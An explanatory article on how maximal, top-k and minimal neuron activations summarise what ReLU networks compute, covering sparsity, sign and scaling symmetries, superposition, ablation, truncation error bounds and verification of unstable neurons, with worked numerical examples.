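# Maximal, top-k and minimal neuron activations as summaries of what a ReLU network computes

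## Neurons, ReLU and the two kinds of activation summary

An activation summary describes what part of a neural network computes by listing a few of its internal values, usually the largest. Researchers use these summaries because a network that labels photographs can produce many thousands of values for a single picture, far more than a person can read. They can either take one unit and collect the pictures that give it its highest values, or take one picture and list the units with the highest values for it. Both methods are used on image classifiers and language models, and they are easy to confuse.

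Many of these networks use ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Later layers therefore don't receive the negative values, which is a first reason to look at the large ones.

### One neuron, worked through

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers into a new list for the next layer, and the last layer produces the output, such as a score for each label a classifier can give. A neuron is the part of a layer that produces one number in its list. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of a hidden layer (one between input and output) that has five neurons because its list has five entries.

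A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds a bias, a number that does not depend on the input. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so only the incoming numbers differ from one picture to the next. A larger incoming number raises the sum if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. Some texts, such as Mehlig's *Artifical Neural Networks* (2019), subtract a threshold instead of adding a bias; a threshold of 2 is the same as a bias of −2.

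The resulting sum is the neuron's pre-activation, which can be negative. An activation function then turns it into the post-activation, the value the next layer receives. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks via Feedforward Design* (2018) presents the neuron as these two stages, a weighted sum plus bias followed by a nonlinear function. With ReLU, the post-activation is max(0, z), where z is the pre-activation, so it equals z when z is positive and is zero otherwise.

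Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a layer of three neurons that receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and to keep things simple it has no bias. Its pre-activation is

(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666

This pre-activation is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the neuron outputs 0.666. The third neuron has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. The same three inputs give it a pre-activation of −3.018, so it outputs zero. A bias shifts the point at which a neuron switches on. With a bias of −1, the first neuron would have a pre-activation of −0.334 and also output zero.

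ReLU maps both −3.018 and −0.334 to zero. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?* that this makes an input that strongly suppresses a neuron indistinguishable from one that merely fails to activate it. According to Mehlig, as many as half of the hidden neurons in a deep ReLU network can output exactly zero, and different inputs leave different neurons active.

### Channels, and how a map becomes one number

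Image classifiers are often convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture. In Mehlig's example, the picture is 10 by 10 pixels and the weights cover a 3 by 3 patch, which fits at 8 by 8 positions. At each position, the network applies the same nine weights and the same threshold. This produces a map of 64 values, which are high where the picture contains the pattern that the weights match, such as an edge. A channel is one such set of shared weights together with its map. A convolutional layer normally has many channels, and in later layers each channel takes input from all the maps of the previous layer.

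Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" for a whole channel and others for a single position in the map. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), which presents a method for attaching verbal labels to the units of vision networks, uses it for a channel, as do many similar papers. A layer with 20 channels of 8 by 8 positions has 20 neurons by the first definition and 1,280 by the second, so "the ten most active neurons" can mean ten channels or ten single positions.

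To rank whole channels, each map must first be reduced to one number. Oikarinen and Weng use the mean over all positions, but note that their method would work with any function that produces a single number. *Summit* (2019), a tool that draws what an image classifier has learned about each class, uses the maximum. Its rationale is that a channel roughly stands for a concept, that the channel's highest value indicates how strongly the concept is present, and that a mean may dampen the channels that matter. For a channel that responds to dog ears, the maximum reflects how clearly an ear appears anywhere in the picture, whereas a sum over the map might reflect how many places contain one.

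Summarizing channels by their mean instead of their maximum can reverse their ranking. Suppose one channel has the value 6.4 at a single position of an 8-by-8 map and zero at the other 63, while another has 0.5 everywhere. The first channel ranks higher by maximum (6.4 to 0.5) but lower by mean (0.1 to 0.5). Neither rule is wrong, but a list based on means will tend to miss a small object in a corner, and one based on maxima will tend to miss a faint texture that fills the picture.

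Language models raise a similar problem because they process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neuron has a separate value at each token. A common approach, described in *Circuit Insights* (2025), is to select the text samples with the highest values and print every token next to its value, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. The reader can then see which passages activated the neuron most and at which tokens.

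### Ranking inputs and ranking neurons

Once each neuron has one number per input, a layer's values fit into a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The small example below uses invented pre-activations, so that negative values remain visible. The ski slope's row and neuron 2's column are marked.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski slope | 4.0 (row maximum) | 1.2 (column maximum) | −2.5 (row minimum) | 1.5 |
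| Beach | 3.6 | −0.4 | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| Street | 4.3 | −1.7 (column minimum) | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Kitchen | 3.1 | −0.9 | −3.0 | 0.7 |

Each column ranks the inputs for one neuron. For neuron 2, the ski slope is the top-activating input and the street is the most inhibiting. With a real dataset, a column may have a million entries, and a researcher looks at a handful from the top. Oikarinen and Weng compute the whole column for each neuron and print the five images with the highest activations beside the label. One comparison method in *Circuit Insights* stores a unit's 1,000 highest values and samples 15 of them, which covers a somewhat wider range than the very highest activations.

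Some researchers look at both the highest and lowest activations. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the visual system of monkeys, ran 1.2 million photographs through a model that predicts each neuron's response, and kept the images ranked highest and lowest. Researchers can also compute an input that maximises a neuron's activation, without using a dataset. Feucht and Bau trace this method to Dumitru Erhan's 2009 work, which started from an arbitrary image and adjusted it step by step to raise the neuron's value. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the resulting images showed lines and curves for neurons in early layers and entire digits for neurons in late layers.

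Each row ranks the neurons for one input. For the ski slope, the top-2 neurons are 1 and 4, and neuron 3 comes last. *Summit* builds its pictures from such rows. Its simpler method marks the k highest channels for each image, then counts how often each channel is marked across all images of a class. A fixed k fits some images badly. If one channel is far more active than the rest, the list still includes k − 1 others, and if fifty channels are about equally active, the list leaves most of them out arbitrarily. *Summit* therefore prefers a second method for channel values, which divides each value by its row total and takes channels from the highest down until their combined share reaches a set threshold, 3 per cent in practice.

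*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) describes a measure that also uses top-k lists. It measures how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a network by the share of neurons that are among the top k of their layer for at least one image. In the table above, this share is one in four for k = 1, because neuron 1 has the largest value in every row, and three in four for k = 2. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) uses lists of the K highest-ranked neurons in each layer to choose training text for language models, but it ranks neurons by an estimate of their impact, so a neuron with a large value may not be on the list.

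The two directions can give very different impressions of the same neuron. Neuron 2 is above zero only for the ski slope, so someone reading its column would suspect that it has to do with snow, yet it is not among the top 2 neurons for any of the four pictures. Neuron 1 has the highest value in all four rows, so listing only the most active neuron would give the same result for the ski slope and the kitchen. The two directions can also differ for the lowest values. Neuron 3 has the lowest value of any neuron for the ski slope, but its own lowest value is for the kitchen.

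Part of the trouble is that a row, unlike a column, compares different neurons, and a value of 4 may not mean as much for one neuron as for another. *Sparse Filtering* (Ngiam, Koh and colleagues), a method for learning features from unlabelled data, deals with this by dividing each feature's values by the square root of the sum of their squares across the dataset. Applying ReLU to the table and then doing the same completely changes the order for the ski slope. Neuron 2 comes first with 1.00, followed by neuron 4 with 0.54 and neuron 1 with 0.53.

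Ngiam and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of sparsity. A layer has population sparsity if only a few features are active for each example, and lifetime sparsity if each feature is active for only a few examples. They cite earlier work in neuroscience showing that the two do not necessarily go together. A summary that lists only a few active neurons for each picture is therefore no evidence that those neurons are selective, since the same few could be active every time.

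### Ablation

Neither ranking shows whether the network uses the top values. Researchers test this by ablation, which means replacing a neuron's value, usually with zero or its mean over many inputs, and running the rest of the network as before. The more the output changes, the more it depended on that neuron. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment on a scene classifier in which setting one "snow" unit to zero lowered the accuracy for ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent.

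The size of such an effect depends partly on the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary choice, because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. The objection seems weaker for a ReLU neuron that is often at zero, but it would apply fully to neuron 1 in the table, which is never at zero. Another option is to use the neuron's value on an input that calls for a different answer. In the experiments of *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), this reduced accuracy more than zero or the mean did, as one would expect, because it pushes the model towards the wrong answer as well as removing information.

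For both top-activating inputs and top-k neurons, it remains open whether ReLU justifies looking at the largest values and how much of the network's behaviour those values capture.

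## Why ReLU directs attention to the largest values

The argument for describing a network by its largest values starts with the fact that ReLU keeps differences between positive values but erases those between negative ones. The other steps are that a neuron at zero adds nothing to the rest of the network, that it matters which end of a neuron's range is positive, and that most neurons are at zero for most inputs. Research on superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, also supports the argument. These steps hold up fairly well, but together they prove less than people usually assume when they describe a network by a list of top values.

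### Ties at zero

Suppose five neurons have the pre-activations 4, 1, −0.1, −2 and −6. The table compares ReLU with tanh (the hyperbolic tangent), an older activation function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

| Pre-activation | 4 | 1 | −0.1 | −2 | −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ReLU | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After tanh | 0.999 | 0.762 | −0.100 | −0.964 | −1.000 |

After ReLU, the top two neurons keep their order and exact values, while the other three tie at zero, so no single neuron is lowest. Tanh keeps all five in order. It compresses extreme values, leaving −2 and −6 only 0.036 apart, but it compresses positive and negative values equally.

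Rankings of inputs have the same problem. If a neuron's activation is above zero for 3 per cent of a million pictures, the other 970,000 tie at zero. A program that sorts the pictures by activation will still return five "lowest" ones, but the choice may depend only on the order of the files.

In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), an early case for ReLU in deep networks, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio classify activation functions by their response to the opposite of a strongly exciting input. An antisymmetric function such as tanh gives a strong negative response, while a one-sided function such as ReLU gives zero. They consider the zero response an advantage of ReLU, partly because biological neurons lack the antisymmetry of tanh.

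### What a zero does to the rest of the network

A neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the next layer's weighted sums, whatever its outgoing weights, so deleting it would leave the output for that input unchanged.

It also drops out of training on that input. Training relies on gradients, which measure how much the network's error would change if a weight or an internal value changed slightly. Raising a pre-activation from −2 to −1.99 still gives zero after ReLU, so the error stays the same and the gradient is zero:

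gradient at the pre-activation = gradient at the post-activation × (1 if z > 0, otherwise 0)

An input that doesn't activate a ReLU neuron doesn't update the weights leading into it. It doesn't update the weights leading out of it either, because their gradient is proportional to the neuron's post-activation, which is zero. Zhang and Sui (2024) conclude in *Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective* that a neuron learns from an example only if the example activates it.

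During training, a computer has to store each layer's values until it has computed the gradients. Because ReLU sets negative values to zero, *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) saves memory by storing only the positive values and their positions, which are all that the gradients require. The stored record doesn't show whether a neuron was at −0.1 or −6, but losing this information doesn't harm training. The method reduced memory use per token by about 30 per cent in two language models that use squared ReLU, which squares the positive values and also sets negative ones to zero.

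Glorot and colleagues worried that ReLU's zeros would block learning, so they compared it with softplus, a smooth version that never quite reaches zero. Without unsupervised pre-training, ReLU had the lower test error on all four of their image datasets (for example, 16.4 against 17.7 per cent on pictures of toys). They guessed that training becomes easier when credit and blame go only to the neurons that are on. The comparison does not isolate this cause, but if they are right, the inputs that switch a neuron on are the natural place to look for what it has learned.

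### Which end is positive

For a tanh neuron, the labels "high" and "low" are a convention. Because tanh(−z) equals −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output for any input. The reversal does swap the neuron's top-activating inputs with its most inhibiting ones, so showing only the top-activating inputs in a summary is an arbitrary choice.

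The same sign flip changes the output of a ReLU network. A neuron with a pre-activation of 4 and an outgoing weight of 2 contributes 8 to the next layer. After the flip, its pre-activation is −4 and it contributes nothing. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys parameter changes that preserve a network's output. It lists the sign flip for tanh. The corresponding change for ReLU is scaling by a positive number, such as multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10.

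This scaling doesn't change a neuron's ranking of inputs, since it multiplies all the neuron's values by the same factor, but it can change the ranking of neurons for an input. In the first section's table, neuron 2 had a value of 1.2 for the ski slope and neuron 1 had 4.0. Scaling neuron 2 by 10 would raise its value to 12 and put it first, without changing what the network computes. The argument from sign therefore supports top-activating inputs better than it supports top-k neurons.

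Several ReLU neurons can also flip together. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trace this to the fact that ReLU is the sum of a symmetric part and a linear part, so that ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. Flipping one neuron leaves a linear remainder, which other neurons can cancel. For instance, for every number x,

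ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) + 1

The left side uses two neurons. The right side uses the same two with the signs of their pre-activations flipped, and the extra 1 can go into the next layer's bias. At x = 0.5, both neurons are on in the first version and off in the second, yet both versions give the same output for every x. The positive end is special for a single neuron in a given network, but the function that the network computes does not always determine which neurons are on.

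### How many neurons are on

Ties at zero would hardly matter if nearly all neurons were on for every input, but Glorot and colleagues expected many to be off and saw this as an advantage. They cite an estimate that only 1 to 4 per cent of the brain's neurons are active at the same time, and they give computational reasons for making artificial networks sparse too. In a dense layer, almost any change to the input alters most of the values, whereas in a sparse layer the set of active neurons can stay roughly the same. A sparse layer can also use more neurons for inputs that contain more information.

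In their ReLU networks, about half the hidden neurons were at zero before training, and in the image classifiers that share rose with training. Part of the increase may come from a penalty they put on activity to encourage zeros. Later work found high sparsity without such a penalty. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, found it in transformers, the design behind most language models, even after training on random labels. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained the same kind of language model with and without a penalty.

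| Source | Network | Penalty on activity | Values at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glorot and colleagues | Four image classifiers | Yes | 68 to 83% |
| Glorot and colleagues | Restaurant reviews, one hidden layer | Yes | 29% |
| Li and colleagues | T5-Base (text) | No | 97% |
| Li and colleagues | ViT-B16 (images) | No | 94% |
| Cetin and colleagues | Language model, 1.5 billion parameters | No | 84% |
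| Cetin and colleagues | The same design | Mild | Over 99% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Nemotron-H, 8 billion parameters | No | 93% |

ReLU makes zeros possible but doesn't guarantee many of them, as the review network shows. The number of active neurons can also vary widely between inputs. In the mildly penalised model of Cetin and colleagues, an average token activated fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer, but the tokens that activated the most neurons often had more than ten times their layer's average. Fragments of web links activated few neurons, while words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. A top-50 list for this model would usually include every active neuron and fill the remaining places with ties at zero, but for the tokens with the most active neurons it would omit most of them.

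Sparsity is a disadvantage when both directions of a quantity matter. A single tanh neuron can signal "brighter on the left" with a positive value and "brighter on the right" with a negative one. ReLU needs two neurons, one for z and one for −z, and Glorot and colleagues note that a ReLU network may need twice as many hidden units to represent such data efficiently.

*Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016) reports that the first-layer filters of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, tend to come in pairs that are nearly exact opposites. It attributes this to ReLU erasing the negative half of each filter's response, so that the network has to learn a second filter to keep that information. This supports reading only the largest activations, since the strongly negative responses erased in one neuron appear as large activations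 in its partner. But the paper also found that the pairing fades in deeper layers, so it is less reliable there.

"Largest" should also mean "farthest from zero". In their image experiments, Glorot and colleagues multiplied the outputs of half the units by −1 to keep a layer's average near zero. The maximum output of those units is zero, which is uninformative, so their lowest values are the informative ones.

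### Superposition and opposite pairs

A feature here is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a dog. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network can store more features than it has neurons, although the features then overlap somewhat. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list, with a ReLU applied to the output.

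In the smallest case, two features, A and B, share one stored number. The network can give A the weight 1 and B the weight −1, so the stored number is A − B. It then reads A as ReLU(A − B) and B as ReLU(B − A).

| Features present (A, B) | Stored number | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8, −0.8 | 0.8, 0 |
| 0, 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

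In the first row, A's presence lowers the reading for B to −0.8. This effect of one feature on the reading of another is called interference, and ReLU removes it. The scheme fails only when both features are present, which happens for one input in 400 if each is independently present 5 per cent of the time. Storing extra features in this way never improved the toy networks without a ReLU, but networks with a ReLU and sparse features learned such opposite pairs over a wide range of conditions.

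On this account, a negative pre-activation is often a by-product of some other feature, and discarding it improves the reading. The toy models also give a reason to distrust small positive values. When five features share two stored numbers, they spread out like the corners of a pentagon. A feature with strength 1 then adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and subtracts about 0.81 from each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative effects, and a slightly negative bias reduces the positive ones.

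In the opposite pair, however, the stored number in the middle has no ReLU, and it is lowest on exactly the inputs where B is strongest. A list of its highest values would therefore miss B, one of its two features. The discarded value of −0.5 for A in the second row also measures B precisely, and it is redundant only because a second output neuron gives B as a positive value.

Opposite pairs may also be less typical of real data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained similar networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of text. Some words tend to occur together, and the networks could use this by letting "December" add to the reading for "Christmas". This interference helps the reconstruction, although ReLU still suppresses false positives. It was most common when the network had little capacity or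 when training kept the weights small. In such a network, the highest readings for "Christmas" would probably come from passages that also mention December, so a large value would partly reflect which other words are present.

### Large, moderate and negative values

Neurons that output zero after ReLU cannot be ranked by their activations, but this gives little information about differences among positive activations. During backpropagation, ReLU multiplies the gradient by 1 whether the pre-activation is 0.1 or 100. A neuron with an activation of 4 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 adds 0.4 to the next layer, while a neuron with an activation of 1 and a weight of 3 adds 3. In the unpenalised model of Cetin and colleagues, an average of 911 neurons per layer were active, so a top-10 list includes about 1 per cent of them. The other 900 might have a large combined effect even if each matters little,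 so the contribution of each group has to be measured.

The size of an activation also doesn't show whether the unit raises or lowers the score of a target class. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) calls this effect on the score the unit's contribution, which can be negative even though the activation after ReLU cannot. In the early layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, channels with large positive contributions tended to also have large negative ones at other positions in the image. Such a channel can rank high on a top-k list even though much of its effect is to lower the class's score.

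Negative pre-activations can still be informative about the neuron. They do not reach the next layer, but a researcher can read them before ReLU is applied. A slight change to the picture will switch on a neuron at −0.1 but not one at −6, which matters for predicting the neuron's behaviour on other inputs. A strongly negative value may also be a result of training. The input may have activated the neuron early on, and the corrections it caused may have pushed the value down.

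Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, accept that ReLU makes large negative values useless as outputs. They argue that the negative weights behind those values are still useful, for example because they keep a banana detector from responding to a duck's bill. Top-activating images are a poor guide to this inhibition because excitation outweighs it in them.

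The argument also depends on activations being exactly zero. Most current language models use smooth activation functions, SiLU or GELU, and according to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), their values are often small but not strictly zero. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that in certain neurons, negative pre-activations distinguish similar inputs that differ in syntax. This requires an activation function that, unlike ReLU, does not set every negative input to zero.

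### Neurons that never switch off

Even with an exact ReLU, a neuron's minimum can be informative. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) calls a neuron stably active if its output equals its pre-activation for every valid input, and stably inactive if its output is always zero. If a neuron is stably active, inputs tie for its minimum only when their pre-activations are equal. Stably inactive neurons have no top-activating inputs worth showing.

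Such neurons can arise easily. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives a sufficient condition: the incoming values, the weights and the bias are all zero or more. If the incoming values come from an earlier ReLU layer, they are already zero or more.

Neuron 1 in the first section's table behaved like this on its four pictures, with values of 4.0, 3.6, 4.3 and 3.1. The next layer's bias could supply the mean, 3.75, so the pictures are distinguished by how far their values are from it. The kitchen has the lowest value and is the farthest from the mean, at 0.65 below. It is therefore the most distinctive picture, but a list of top-activating inputs would put it last.

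The sign is a convention here too. As long as z stays between 0 and 10, one could replace the neuron with another that outputs 10 − z, flip the signs of its outgoing weights and adjust the next layer's biases. The network would compute the same function, but the kitchen would be the top-activating input.

The joint effect of a group of such neurons depends even less on the individual neurons. Because they are always on, this effect is a single linear map, and *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* proves that K + 1 ReLU units are enough to reproduce it for K outputs, whatever the size of the original group. Eleven neurons with different top-activating inputs could therefore replace fifty always-on neurons that feed ten outputs.

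Proving that a neuron never switches off requires finding its lowest possible pre-activation over all valid inputs, which is too slow to do for every neuron in a large network. Researchers more often have only the minimum over a dataset, so they may wrongly treat a neuron as always on. When its pre-activation is negative, this misstates the neuron's contribution by the size of its outgoing weight times how far the pre-activation is below zero. With an outgoing weight of 2 and a pre-activation of −0.3, the error is 0.6.

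## What fixes the output, and what a top-k summary leaves out

For inputs close to a given one, a ReLU network computes a fixed weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. The network's weights and biases and its on/off pattern (which neurons are above zero) determine that sum. A top-k list usually isn't enough to determine it, because the list omits some of the neurons that are on, and their combined effect can be larger than the effect of the neurons listed.

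### The formula near one input

Take a network with one hidden layer. Let the matrix W₁ hold the incoming weights, with one row per neuron, and let b₁ be the list of biases. For an input x, the pre-activations are

z = W₁x + b₁

Applying ReLU has the same effect as multiplying each pre-activation by 1 if its neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. Let D be the matrix with these ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The post-activations are then Dz. The output layer has weights W₂ and biases b₂ and applies no ReLU, so the output is

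y = W₂Dz + b₂ = W₂DW₁x + W₂Db₁ + b₂

D changes only when a neuron switches on or off. If no pre-activation is zero, a small enough change to x switches no neuron, so the same formula holds for all inputs near x. For deeper networks, *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (Yu and Gao, 2024) uses one such matrix per hidden layer.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) proves that a single formula holds for all inputs with the same on/off pattern. Its example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The first-layer pre-activations are x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Whenever the first neuron in this layer is on and the second is off, the scores are 0.5(x₁ − x₂) for class 1 and the negative of that for class 2, so class 1 wins. The input (1, −1) gives 1 against −1, and (3, −5) gives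 4 against −4. The guarantee for class 1 depends on the second neuron being off as well as the first being on. For (5, 4), both neurons are on and class 2 wins by 0.4 to −0.4.

A complete pattern is rarely a readable summary, since it has an entry for every neuron. Gopinath and colleagues note that the full pattern of one input may also fit only that input and a few that closely resemble it. They therefore look for shorter patterns, often within one layer, that leave out every neuron the guarantee doesn't need.

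The number of different formulas also grows quickly with the number of neurons. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, show a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and five hidden neurons that has 12 formulas. The maximum for two inputs and one layer of five neurons is 16.

A list of all the positive post-activations shows which neurons are on and determines the output for x, because multiplying its values by W₂ and adding b₂ gives y. A top-k list does the same only if k is at least the number of neurons that are on.

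### The error from dropping neurons

Suppose one neuron has the value 5 and an outgoing weight of +1, while six others each have the value 1 and an outgoing weight of −1. With no output bias, the output is 5 − 6 = −1. If we keep only the most active neurons and set the others to zero, the output changes as follows.

| Neurons kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

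The top neuron alone gives the wrong sign, and the sign is right only when all seven neurons are included. Choosing k by the share of total activation wouldn't help much here, because the top six neurons account for 10 of the 11 units, or 91 per cent, and still give an output of zero.

The size of the error is easy to bound. If neuron i has the value hᵢ and the outgoing weight wᵢ, it adds wᵢhᵢ to the output. Dropping a group of neurons therefore changes the output by the sum of their wᵢhᵢ, and

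size of the error ≤ sum of |wᵢ|hᵢ over the dropped neurons

In the example, the six dropped neurons each add 1 × 1 to the bound, so the bound is 6. The actual error, the difference between 5 and −1, is also 6 because all the dropped contributions have the same sign. If three of the six weights were +1 instead, the dropped contributions would cancel and the top neuron alone would give the correct output of 5, but the bound would still be 6.

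For a layer with many weakly active neurons, the bound can be much larger than the actual error. If 900 dropped neurons each have the value 0.1 and an outgoing weight of +1 or −1, the bound is 90, but if the signs were random, the typical error would be about 3 (0.1 times the square root of 900). Trained weights needn't behave like random ones, so researchers also run trained models on their top-k neurons alone and measure the result.

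The bound suggests ranking neurons by |wᵢ|hᵢ rather than by hᵢ alone, which ignores the weights. For a given k, keeping the neurons with the largest |wᵢ|hᵢ makes the bound as small as possible. *WINA* (2025), a method for speeding up language models by skipping neurons, similarly multiplies each neuron's value by the size of its outgoing weights. It proves that this ranking minimises the expected squared error for a single layer, assuming that the outgoing weight vectors of different neurons are orthogonal.

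That assumption removes the interactions between dropped neurons, which cause most of the error in the seven-neuron example. The squared error is 36, with 6 coming from the six dropped neurons' squared contributions and 30 from the products between different neurons. With a single output, each neuron has only one outgoing weight, and two nonzero numbers cannot be orthogonal. The *WINA* ranking would keep the same top neuron and make the same error.

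If the example's output is the pre-activation of a neuron in the next layer, the top-1 summary also gets that neuron's state wrong. The true pre-activation is −1, so the neuron is off, but the summary gives 5, which would turn it on. ReLU never enlarges the difference between two values, and here it reduces the error from 6 to 5. Later weights can enlarge the error again, so an outgoing weight of 3 would turn the error of 5 into 15.

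*SVDP* (2026), which predicts which neurons a language model can skip, derives the exact error that wrong predictions cause. Only skipped neurons with positive pre-activations contribute to this error.

### Distance to switching

Negative pre-activations don't affect the output for the current input, but they help show how far the current formula extends.

For a first-layer neuron with weights 3 and 4, the pre-activation rises fastest when the input moves in the direction of the weights, at √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance. If the pre-activation is −0.05, the input has to move at least 0.05 / 5 = 0.01 to reach the point where the neuron switches on. If it is −10, the input has to move at least 2.

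The general formula is

distance to switching = |pre-activation| / length of the incoming weights

This also applies to active neurons. A neuron with the same weights and a pre-activation of 0.05 would rank low on a top-k list, although it is 0.01 from switching off.

Dividing the pre-activation by the length of the weights matters when comparing neurons, because scaling a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number changes its values but not its distance from switching. A neuron with weights 0.03 and 0.04 and a pre-activation of −0.05 is one unit from switching, a hundred times as far as the first neuron was at the same pre-activation.

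For neurons in later layers, Yu and Gao replace the incoming weights with the combined weights that lead from the input to the neuron under the current pattern. They consider the division essential because pre-activations vary greatly in size between layers. The result is exact only if no earlier neuron switches on the way.

Gradients don't contain this information because they describe only the current formula. The neuron at −0.05 contributes nothing to the gradient, but if its outgoing weight is 10, moving the input by 0.11 in the direction of its incoming weights raises its pre-activation to 0.5 and adds 5 to the output. Yu and Gao argue that such switches mislead searches that follow the gradient, such as searches for small changes to a picture that make a classifier fail. Their method treats the on/off states as additional variables to adjust, and they report better results for these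 attacks, for image generation and for choosing actions in reinforcement learning.

An extremely large value can also indicate how large these distances are. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) considers a layer in which one incoming number dominates the rest. If this number is large enough and the neurons' weights don't cancel its effect, every neuron in the layer is far from switching. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and 4, no bias and incoming numbers 1,000 and 1 has a pre-activation of 3,004. Its distance from switching, measured in the layer's own incoming numbers, is about 601.

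### Stable and unstable neurons

Verification tools try to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in some range, such as all pictures that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. To do this, they compute lower and upper bounds for each pre-activation. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls a neuron active if its lower bound is above zero, inactive if its upper bound is zero or less, and unstable otherwise. Active and inactive neurons are the stable ones from the previous section, and their entries in D are the same for every input in the range.

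*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) proves that if each input to a first-layer neuron changes by at most ε, the neuron's pre-activation changes by at most ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values. For the weights 3 and 4, that bound is 7ε.

| Pre-activation at the centre | ε | Lower and upper bound | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.1 | −0.75, 0.65 | Unstable |
| −10 | 0.1 | −10.7, −9.3 | Inactive |
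| −10 | 2 | −24, 4 | Unstable |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.3, 10.7 | Active |

Once a tool fixes the state of every unstable neuron, a single formula remains. Each unstable neuron has two possible states, so U unstable neurons produce at most 2ᵁ cases.

*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) contains a small example with four inputs, u₁ to u₄, each ranging from −1 to 1. The task is to find the highest possible output.

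| Neuron | Pre-activation | Bounds | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5u₁ + u₂ | −1.5, 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5u₁ + u₃ | −1.5, 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | u₄ | −1, 1 | −1 |
| 4 | u₂ + 2 | 1, 3 | 1 |

Neuron 4 is active throughout, so u₂ + 2 can replace it, and the other three are unstable. The quickest estimate takes the most favourable value of each neuron separately: 1.5 + 2 × 1.5 − 0 + 3 = 7.5. Neuron 3 has a negative outgoing weight, so its most favourable value is its lowest post-activation. In general, an upper bound on the output needs the upper bounds of neurons with positive outgoing weights and the lower bounds of those with negative ones. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof-checking language Lean, therefore separates positive and negative weights.

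The true maximum is 6.5. The estimate of 7.5 is too high because neuron 1 reaches its maximum only at u₁ = 1 and neuron 2 only at u₁ = −1. A tool can get closer by replacing the ReLU of an unstable neuron with a straight line that joins ReLU's values at the neuron's lower and upper bounds. This line never falls below ReLU between those bounds, and it preserves the neuron's dependence on the shared input u₁. Using it for neurons 1 and 2 lowers the estimate to 7. Treating their on and off states as separate cases then gives exactly 6.5.

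The line depends on how negative the lower bound is. With bounds of −1.5 and 1.5, it overestimates ReLU by up to 0.75. Raising the lower bound to −0.1 reduces the largest overestimate to about 0.09. The negative end of a neuron's range therefore affects what a tool can prove.

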